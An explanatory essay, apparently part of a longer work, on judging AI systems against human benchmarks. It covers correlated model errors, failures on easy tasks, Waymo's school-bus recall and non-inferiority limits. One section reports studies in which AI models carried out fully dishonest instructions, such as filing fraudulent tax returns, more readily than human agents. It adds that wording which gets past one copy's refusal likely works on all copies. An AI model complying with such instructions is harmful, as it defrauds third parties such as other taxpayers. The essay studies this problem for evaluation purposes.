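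A more useful reply is to compare whole offices rather than individual officers. The city could decide in advance that the chance of exposure must stay above 80%, which would require it to keep at least 80 people, however accurate the software became. It could also insist on software that refuses unlawful orders and test it with fake ones, although the test would cover only orders that somebody had thought of. Comparing whole societies is much harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. They concede that many of these social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people.

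### What the status quo leaves out

In 1800, a learner that did exactly as well as many institutions would have enforced slavery. The Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, observes that people with very different moral views also see a catastrophe in the present. For someone who gives equal weight to people everywhere, it is the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases each year. For an opponent of abortion, it is the more than 70 million abortions a year, and for a critic of factory farming, it is the tens of billions of animals living in misery. None of them would be content with a learner that kept things as they are.

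Removing the obvious flaws might not be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace, and argue that it could still fall far short of what is possible. One of their reasons bears on Armstrong's mixture. At present, giving people pleasure and giving them what they want require similar policies, because money, education and health usually promote both. The two aims would diverge for a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds, and the best future by one standard might achieve almost none of what is possible by the other.

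In *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) supposes for illustration that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that the future is then worth 10% of the best feasible one. The status quo trajectory is therefore worth 8% of the best on average. Removing every risk to survival would add 2 percentage points, whereas making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72. A learner that matched the status quo trajectory would meet the standard of doing no worse than people, but would still be 92 points short of the best feasible future.

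On this percentage scale, a future is worth less than half as much as the best possible future if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a gamble can be better in this sense and still be wrong to take, since it would risk other people's lives.

We can accept all this without returning to an ideal standard. MacAskill thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would aim instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can find its own way to a very good future. In this state, the risk of extinction is very low, many moral views can flourish, many options remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. An evaluator can make comparisons on this basis, such as whether three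 years with the assistant leave the family with more good options than three years without it.

The fractions can also mislead. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren, since our own world with all its suffering removed might be worth no more than that. The fractions also need a single scale. MacAskill suggests that people who reject objective moral facts can think in terms of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. But if values are constructed, two equally good processes might leave the same person with different preferences, and then there is no single best future to measure others against.

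### The cost of holding out for better

If an AI assistant doesn't choose a family's insurance, the parents will, probably with little time to compare policies. Kosoy's argument for running a Hippocratic AI relies on the same fact, because people would otherwise have to look for a better design unaided. Any bar above human performance keeps some helpful learners out of use while people go on making their usual mistakes.

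Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this case for AI that far exceeds human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without such AI is no risk-free baseline, and Bostrom compares the decision to a heart patient's choice about dangerous surgery. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure *x*, launching it raises life expectancy when

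(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

The later models assume that safety can improve over time and give less weight to the distant future. In these models, it is often best to wait, but seldom for more than a few years. If researchers can improve safety fastest once they have the finished system to study, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers.

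One critic took the argument as a justification for people who would kill 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even under the model's assumptions, and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. The models also count only people alive now, leaving out the later generations that extinction would prevent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse counting only people alive now, all things considered. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much risk to accept, but the demand to count what is lost by waiting is reasonable.

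The parents in the household make 100 purchases a month and regret 12 of them. Today's assistant would reduce the number they regret to 10, and a better one that will be ready in two years would reduce it to 5.

| Plan | Regrets in the first two years | Regrets per month afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the better assistant | 288 | 5 |
| Use today's assistant and keep it | 240 | 10 |
| Use today's assistant, then switch | 240 | 5 |

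If the family waits for a better assistant, it has 48 extra regrets in the meantime. The better assistant offsets these in about ten months compared with keeping today's assistant for good, but the family would still have fewer regrets overall if it used today's assistant now and switched later. Starting with a low bar and raising it is therefore better than setting a high bar from the start, provided the family really can switch.

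That condition is hard to meet. The assistant may hold years of records that a rival can't read, and its maker may put less effort into a better version while the old one still sells. Cancelling a subscription also doesn't undo what happened during it. A child who gave up the violin at nine won't necessarily return to it at eleven, and parents whose tastes have changed may no longer see anything to correct.

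Commercial aviation shows how much safety standards can improve. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), about one flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, and it took 50 years for deaths per kilometre travelled to fall by a factor of about 100. Early passengers accepted a level of danger that nobody would accept now, and what investigators learned made flying safer for later passengers. But *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* offers the example as a warning, because AI is changing much faster than the institutions that would have to adapt. People could also learn from plane crashes because each one left the rest of the world intact.

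### Bars that rise with the stakes

An evaluator who finds the average parent too easy to match can choose a stricter human comparator.

The obvious stricter bar is the best human, but the person with the best record may just have been lucky. If ten relatives all have a true regret rate of 12% and each makes 100 purchases, the best of them will typically have about 7 regrets. A learner with 9 would then fail against someone who was no better than the rest. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of purchases to pick the best relative and another to measure that person's regret rate. When several measures matter, there may also be no single best person. An evaluator can then use the γ-superhuman measure and raise the required share of people from half to nine in ten as learners improve.

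A careful human is an easier standard to find, because the parents are careful some of the time. Suppose they made 20 of their 100 purchases late at night and regretted 6 of those, along with 6 of the other 80. Their careful rate is then 7.5 regrets per 100 purchases, so an assistant with 10 per 100 does better than the parents do overall but worse than they do at other times of day. The law already judges drivers by what a careful driver would do. Somebody still has to decide what counts as careful, and it shouldn't be a company that sells assistants.

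A higher bar is to compare the learner with a human who has had time to reflect. Dai has proposed an extreme version, judging the learner by what idealised people would conclude in a safe, familiar and supportive environment where nobody could manipulate them. Simulating such people would take far too much computation, so the AI would learn from actual people and treat what they say as evidence about the idealised ones. Another researcher objected that real people in a situation may judge it better than idealised people considering it from a distance. The reply was that the idealised people could choose to have whatever experiences they thought would improve their judgement.

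That answer works only if reflection leads to a definite conclusion. When values are partly constructed, the choice of experiences may determine what people conclude, and the comparator becomes as hard to specify as the true values it was meant to replace. A more modest comparator is still useful, such as rested parents who take their time over the ten largest decisions of the year.

None of these comparators accounts for how much damage a learner can do. One way to include it is to hold the learner to the mother's average loss of $10 per decision and calculate the highest error rate that allows. In the table, the cost of a mistake is whatever the family can't get back. The last column shows how many decisions in a row the assistant would have to get right to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is no higher than this limit.

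| Decision | Cost of a mistake | Highest error rate allowed | Correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat that the family can post back | $20 | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| Insurance with a cancellation fee | $200 | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| $1,000 investment | $500 | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| Whole pension | $30,000 | 1 in 3,000 | About 9,000 |

The bar rises with the assistant's power and falls when a decision is easy to undo. It should probably rise faster than this for the largest losses, since losing $30,000 once can hurt a family more than losing $10 three thousand times. It also has to apply to running totals, because an assistant that moved $500 out of the pension every month would otherwise face a low bar each time and empty the fund in ten years, much as the city emptied its housing office.

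No family moves its pension 9,000 times, so an assistant can't meet the standard in the bottom row with its record from one family alone. Records from other families would help only if those families' circumstances were similar enough. Without such evidence, the assistant can recommend moving the pension, but the parents should decide.

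## How should errors that people do not make be counted?

Even a standard that is stricter for more serious mistakes counts each mistake separately, so a system whose mistakes all happen at once can look better than it is.

Suppose a thousand officials each decide one benefit claim a week, with an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong. They average 50 errors a week, and the number is almost always between 30 and 70. The government then replaces them with a thousand copies of one model that errs 2% of the time. In the extreme case, either all the copies err in a given week or none do. They still average 20 errors a week, but they make none in about 49 weeks out of 50 and 1,000 in the other.

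If every error does the same harm, the model is 2.5 times as good as the officials. But suppose harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous errors, so that twice as many errors do four times the damage. Expected harm is then the square of the average number of errors plus the variance, which measures how much that number varies from week to week.

| | Average errors | Variance | Expected harm |
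|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 50 | 47.5 | about 2,548 |
| Copies of one model | 20 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

The model is nearly eight times worse by this measure. Its error rate would have to fall to about 0.25% for it to match the officials.

Harm can grow this way when the capacity to correct errors is limited. If an appeals office can correct 100 wrong decisions a week, it can correct all of the officials' errors. In the model's bad week, the office leaves 900 errors uncorrected, an average of 18 a week over time. But correlated errors, which many decisions share because one system made them all, can also be easier to fix. If the model underpays a thousand families by $5 each, somebody will probably notice, and a single correction can repay everyone.

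The officials' errors aren't fully independent either, since they attend the same training and read the same guidance. If the correlation between any two officials' errors were about 0.37, the officials would do as much expected harm as the model. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people who got an everyday reasoning question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later in the session. Their mistakes were therefore not just random slips, but this doesn't show that different people make the same ones. An evaluator has to measure the correlation between errors for both the officials and the model.

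### Different models, same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to use several models. If ten models handled 100 claims each and erred independently, expected harm would fall from 20,000 to 2,360, slightly less than the officials'. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.5, expected harm would still be 11,180.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

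As expected, models from the same company agreed more. But more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so a government that bought the ten best models would get less protection than it hoped. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer that people would choose too, but the study didn't include people.

Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. One worry is that an applicant whom the algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this using real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview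 the same quarter, and 75% would get none.

Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. The comparison is also with random choice rather than with human recruiters, who share prejudices too. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and applicants chose between offers. When all the firms used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because those the model favoured had more offers to choose from. The firms did best with the latest models, whose accuracy made up for their similarity. Monoculture therefore helps some people and harms others, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that correlated biases make the rates of exclusion unequal.

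These measurements need a right answer, which constructed values may not have. If a million families haven't settled how much music lessons matter, and one assistant nudges them all towards saving the money instead, no single family's choice is clearly an error. But the families become more alike, and fewer of them can show the others what it is like to have a child learning music at home. An evaluator can still measure that loss of variety. Kim and colleagues cite research on creative tasks that found language models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do.

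### Failing at what people find easy

Other machine errors are strange because the task is simple. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. A model can be scored on one try at one question or, more strictly, on whether it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all.

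| | One question, one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| People | 90.8% | Not measured |

The best models beat people on a single try, even though the researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed. The human score is also inflated, because the researchers kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. Before that selection, people were right 80.3% of the time.

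The second column doesn't show that people are more consistent, since nobody tested them that way. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, and whose errors were independent, would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time. The exam does show that people and models fail on different kinds of questions. People were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models did worst on images and best on mathematics.

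The best model's failures were also very repeatable. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of solving a question at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of solving it all four times, so asking again after a failure hardly helped. Asking a different model might not help either. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they rarely failed the other three.

An error that people don't make is in one respect better than one they do, because a person looking at the same picture would often catch it. If a person misses 9% of such questions and a model misses 2%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.2% of the time. But it is hard to get people to check. Parents who have seen an assistant complete a difficult tax return, for example, are unlikely to check whether it counted the children correctly in a booking form. They would be right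 to trust a human accountant that far, but a machine's success on hard tasks is much weaker evidence that it will succeed on easy ones.

### Carrying out an order that a person would refuse

An assistant can also do harm by carrying out instructions that a person might refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compared what happened when people delegated tasks to human agents and to machines. People didn't always ask the machines for more cheating, but the machines were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

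An overall error rate can hide such a difference. Suppose people send an accountant 1,000 instructions, of which 10 are dishonest. A human accountant makes mistakes on 50 of the honest ones and carries out 3 of the dishonest ones. A machine makes mistakes on 20 of the honest ones and carries out 8 of the dishonest ones. The machine has fewer failures in total, 28 against the human's 53, but it carries out more than twice as many frauds.

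The problem is even worse if the client does the scoring. A father who asks for a false tax return and gets one has no regrets, so the return counts as a success in the household's regret rate. Kosoy's Hippocratic principle wouldn't rule it out either, because the principle is based on the user's own view of outcomes and the cost falls on other taxpayers. A value learner that serves one person well therefore needs a separate limit on what it does to everyone else.

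The newest models may refuse more often than the ones in this study. An evaluator can check by sending them dishonest requests, but the result will depend on the wording. This dependence matters more for a model than for a profession, because a phrase that gets past one copy of a model will probably get past the others, while one accountant may agree to help a dishonest client and the next may call the police.

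### The careful and competent driver

Automated driving is the only field in which governments have turned a comparison with people into detailed law. A UN regulation requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) reported that the regulation has support from Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States. Countries had six months to object after the text reached the UN Secretary-General in July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026).

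The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles, explains that a careful and competent driver is better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

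Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the "careful and competent" standard too low for machines. Others feared that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives, and companies objected that nobody had defined a higher standard. The government proposes to keep the current standard and assess it through behaviours, including hazard perception, obeying traffic rules and dealing with other road users. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, since some may use a reference driver and others a set of behaviours.

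Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of average drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars go. By this comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, or about 3 compared with the 58 expected for human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

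The legal standard is a careful driver, not an average one, but Waymo's rate of serious crashes is so far below average that this may not matter. A careful driver would need about a nineteenth of the average rate to match it. Even if Waymo was lucky and the true figure were 9, a careful driver would need less than a sixth of the average rate.

But the improvement was uneven. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, and front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48%. The safety charity RoSPA has warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences like this. Such comparisons also leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash.

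### Passing the school bus

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

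All 3,067 vehicles had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board then looked at, among other things, how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to issue a recall.

Waymo said the fix made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted five more incidents in November after the update. The district had asked the company to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day.

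It can be hard to say whose error is being counted. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It asked a remote human assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Scoring only the software would leave the mistake off Waymo's record, even though the children at the stop were exposed to it. The comparison should cover the car together with the people who advise it.

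In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The inquiry concerns whether the repair worked and why the incidents continued. A better crash record than human drivers have doesn't settle either question, so in practice Waymo has to meet a standard based on human drivers and also repair known defects.

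Testing cars individually can also miss the danger of many failing at once. The Department for Transport reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, such vehicles will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers, but that doesn't follow if they fail together. In December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco because the traffic lights were out, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). If one car stops at a junction because the lights are out, it is a nuisance, and an examiner might even approve of its caution, but a fleet that does the same can close a road to ambulances.

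### Amending the standard

The simplest change is to set a separate limit for each kind of error. If *r*ₖ is the rate of errors of kind *k*, the learner L passes only if

*r*ₖ(L) ≤ *r*ₖ(C) + *m*ₖ for every *k*,

where C is the human comparator and each *m*ₖ is a non-inferiority margin, fixed in advance. The machine accountant would fail on fraud, however few arithmetic mistakes it made.

For an error that people never make, *r*ₖ(C) is zero, so the margin alone sets the limit. Somebody has to decide how many such errors are tolerable, because comparing the learner with people can't settle that. Ruling out a rare error can also take thousands of test decisions, as with the family's pension. With many limits, some good systems will fail by chance. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a learner, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time.

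A second possibility is to add up the errors, weighting each by how serious it is and how easily someone can undo it. The figures below are invented, with the same overall error rates as in the benefits example.

| Kind of error | Weight | Officials, per 10,000 claims | Model, per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 1 | 450 | 150 |
| Benefit wrongly stopped, then restored | 10 | 49 | 45 |
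| Benefit wrongly stopped, leading to eviction | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Total errors | | 500 | 200 |
| Weighted total | | 1,940 | 5,600 |

The model makes fewer errors but does more harm. The officials do less harm as long as an eviction is more than 85 times as bad as a late payment, so people needn't agree that it is exactly 1,000 times as bad. Weighting errors is more lenient than setting a separate limit for each kind, since a large improvement in one kind can make up for a small loss in another. That is reasonable for late payments, but I doubt many people would accept it for fraud.

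Neither method deals with errors that occur together. The government could limit shared failures, for instance by requiring that no single fault affect more claims in a week than the appeals office can correct. It could meet that limit by keeping some officials, by using models whose errors it has checked for correlation, or by updating the copies at different times. Quantilizers limit how often a learner takes unusual actions, but a limit on each copy doesn't stop all the copies from taking the same unusual action on the same day.

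Shared failures are also harder to test for than they seem. The thousand identical copies make 52,000 decisions a year, but because they all succeed or fail together, a year gives only 52 independent observations. To show with 95% confidence that bad weeks are rarer than 1 in 50, the government would need 149 good weeks in a row, or almost three years. It would do better to look for shared faults deliberately, by giving the copies strange forms or simulating a power cut.

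The last change is to introduce a learner gradually and watch what it does. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report on their performance, and British ministers must assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. A company can also try each update on a small part of its fleet.

Gradual use catches common faults much better than rare ones. Waymo's faulty release led to 12 citations across 3,067 vehicles. If the company had put it on only 31 of them for the same period, it should have expected about 0.12 citations, so it would probably have seen nothing wrong. A trial near schools, with someone watching every encounter with a bus, would have had a better chance of revealing the fault. Gradual use therefore still depends on guessing where faults will appear, or on being able to reverse a change quickly when the guess is wrong.

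### Is this a double standard?

Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should ask what an exemplary professional would do in its position, then adjust for how an AI's situation differs from a person's. For example, Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or stop to consult a colleague, and some people try repeatedly to trick it. The constitution also notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

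A good accountant doesn't deceive others on a client's behalf, and that provides a standard for judging the tax return. After the adjustments, a model may have to be stricter than the accountant. An accountant who accepts one client's unlikely story takes a small risk, while a model that accepts it takes the same risk with everybody who tells that story. The test is less useful to an outside evaluator, who has to say how large each adjustment should be. It also helps little with the violin, because there is no profession whose members know how much a family should care about music.

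Holding a model to a stricter limit than a person applies the same standard to a larger responsibility, although critics could call such adjustments a double standard. The test is whether we would be equally strict with a person in the model's position. A civil servant who writes the guidance that a thousand officials follow can do much more damage than an official who decides one claim a week, and most people would expect the guidance to go through more checks than a single claim. A model that decides every claim is in the civil servant's position.

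Another good reason is that software is easier to correct than people are. Waymo changed the software in 3,067 cars in less than two weeks, and nobody could retrain 3,067 drivers that quickly. A regulator who insists on a software repair therefore improves safety much more than one who puts the same effort into correcting drivers, even if human drivers pass stopped school buses more often.

Unfamiliar errors also deserve some extra suspicion because they may be signs of others that nobody has found. If an official occasionally misreads a date, we have a good idea of what else that person might get wrong, but we don't when a model cuts off every claimant whose form has a coffee stain. This suspicion should weaken as evidence accumulates, and Waymo's 271 million miles provide a lot of evidence about how often its cars hurt people.

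Punishing an error merely because it looks absurd is much harder to defend. A child hit by a self-driving car that makes a strange mistake is hurt no worse than a child hit by a driver looking at a phone. If regulators had kept Waymo off the road until it made no strange mistakes, and people had driven those miles instead, the human benchmark implies there would have been 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The Austin district's request was far more proportionate, since keeping the cars away from schools for a few hours a day would preserve most of the benefit. Tanya Topka, who heads the regulator's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had kept them away.

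The law requires self-driving cars to be "careful and competent", which is also the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. People often fall short of it without anyone noticing, whereas a self-driving car records what it does. Self-driving cars may therefore face stricter enforcement of the same rule, and the fairest response would be to enforce it better against people.

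A system can reduce total harm while moving some of it onto people who used to be safer. Nothing in Waymo's crash figures suggests that this has happened to schoolchildren, but a 95% fall in serious crashes across all road users couldn't rule it out. The same objection would apply to a new road layout that saved drivers' lives but endangered children outside a school, and we would expect its engineers to answer it.
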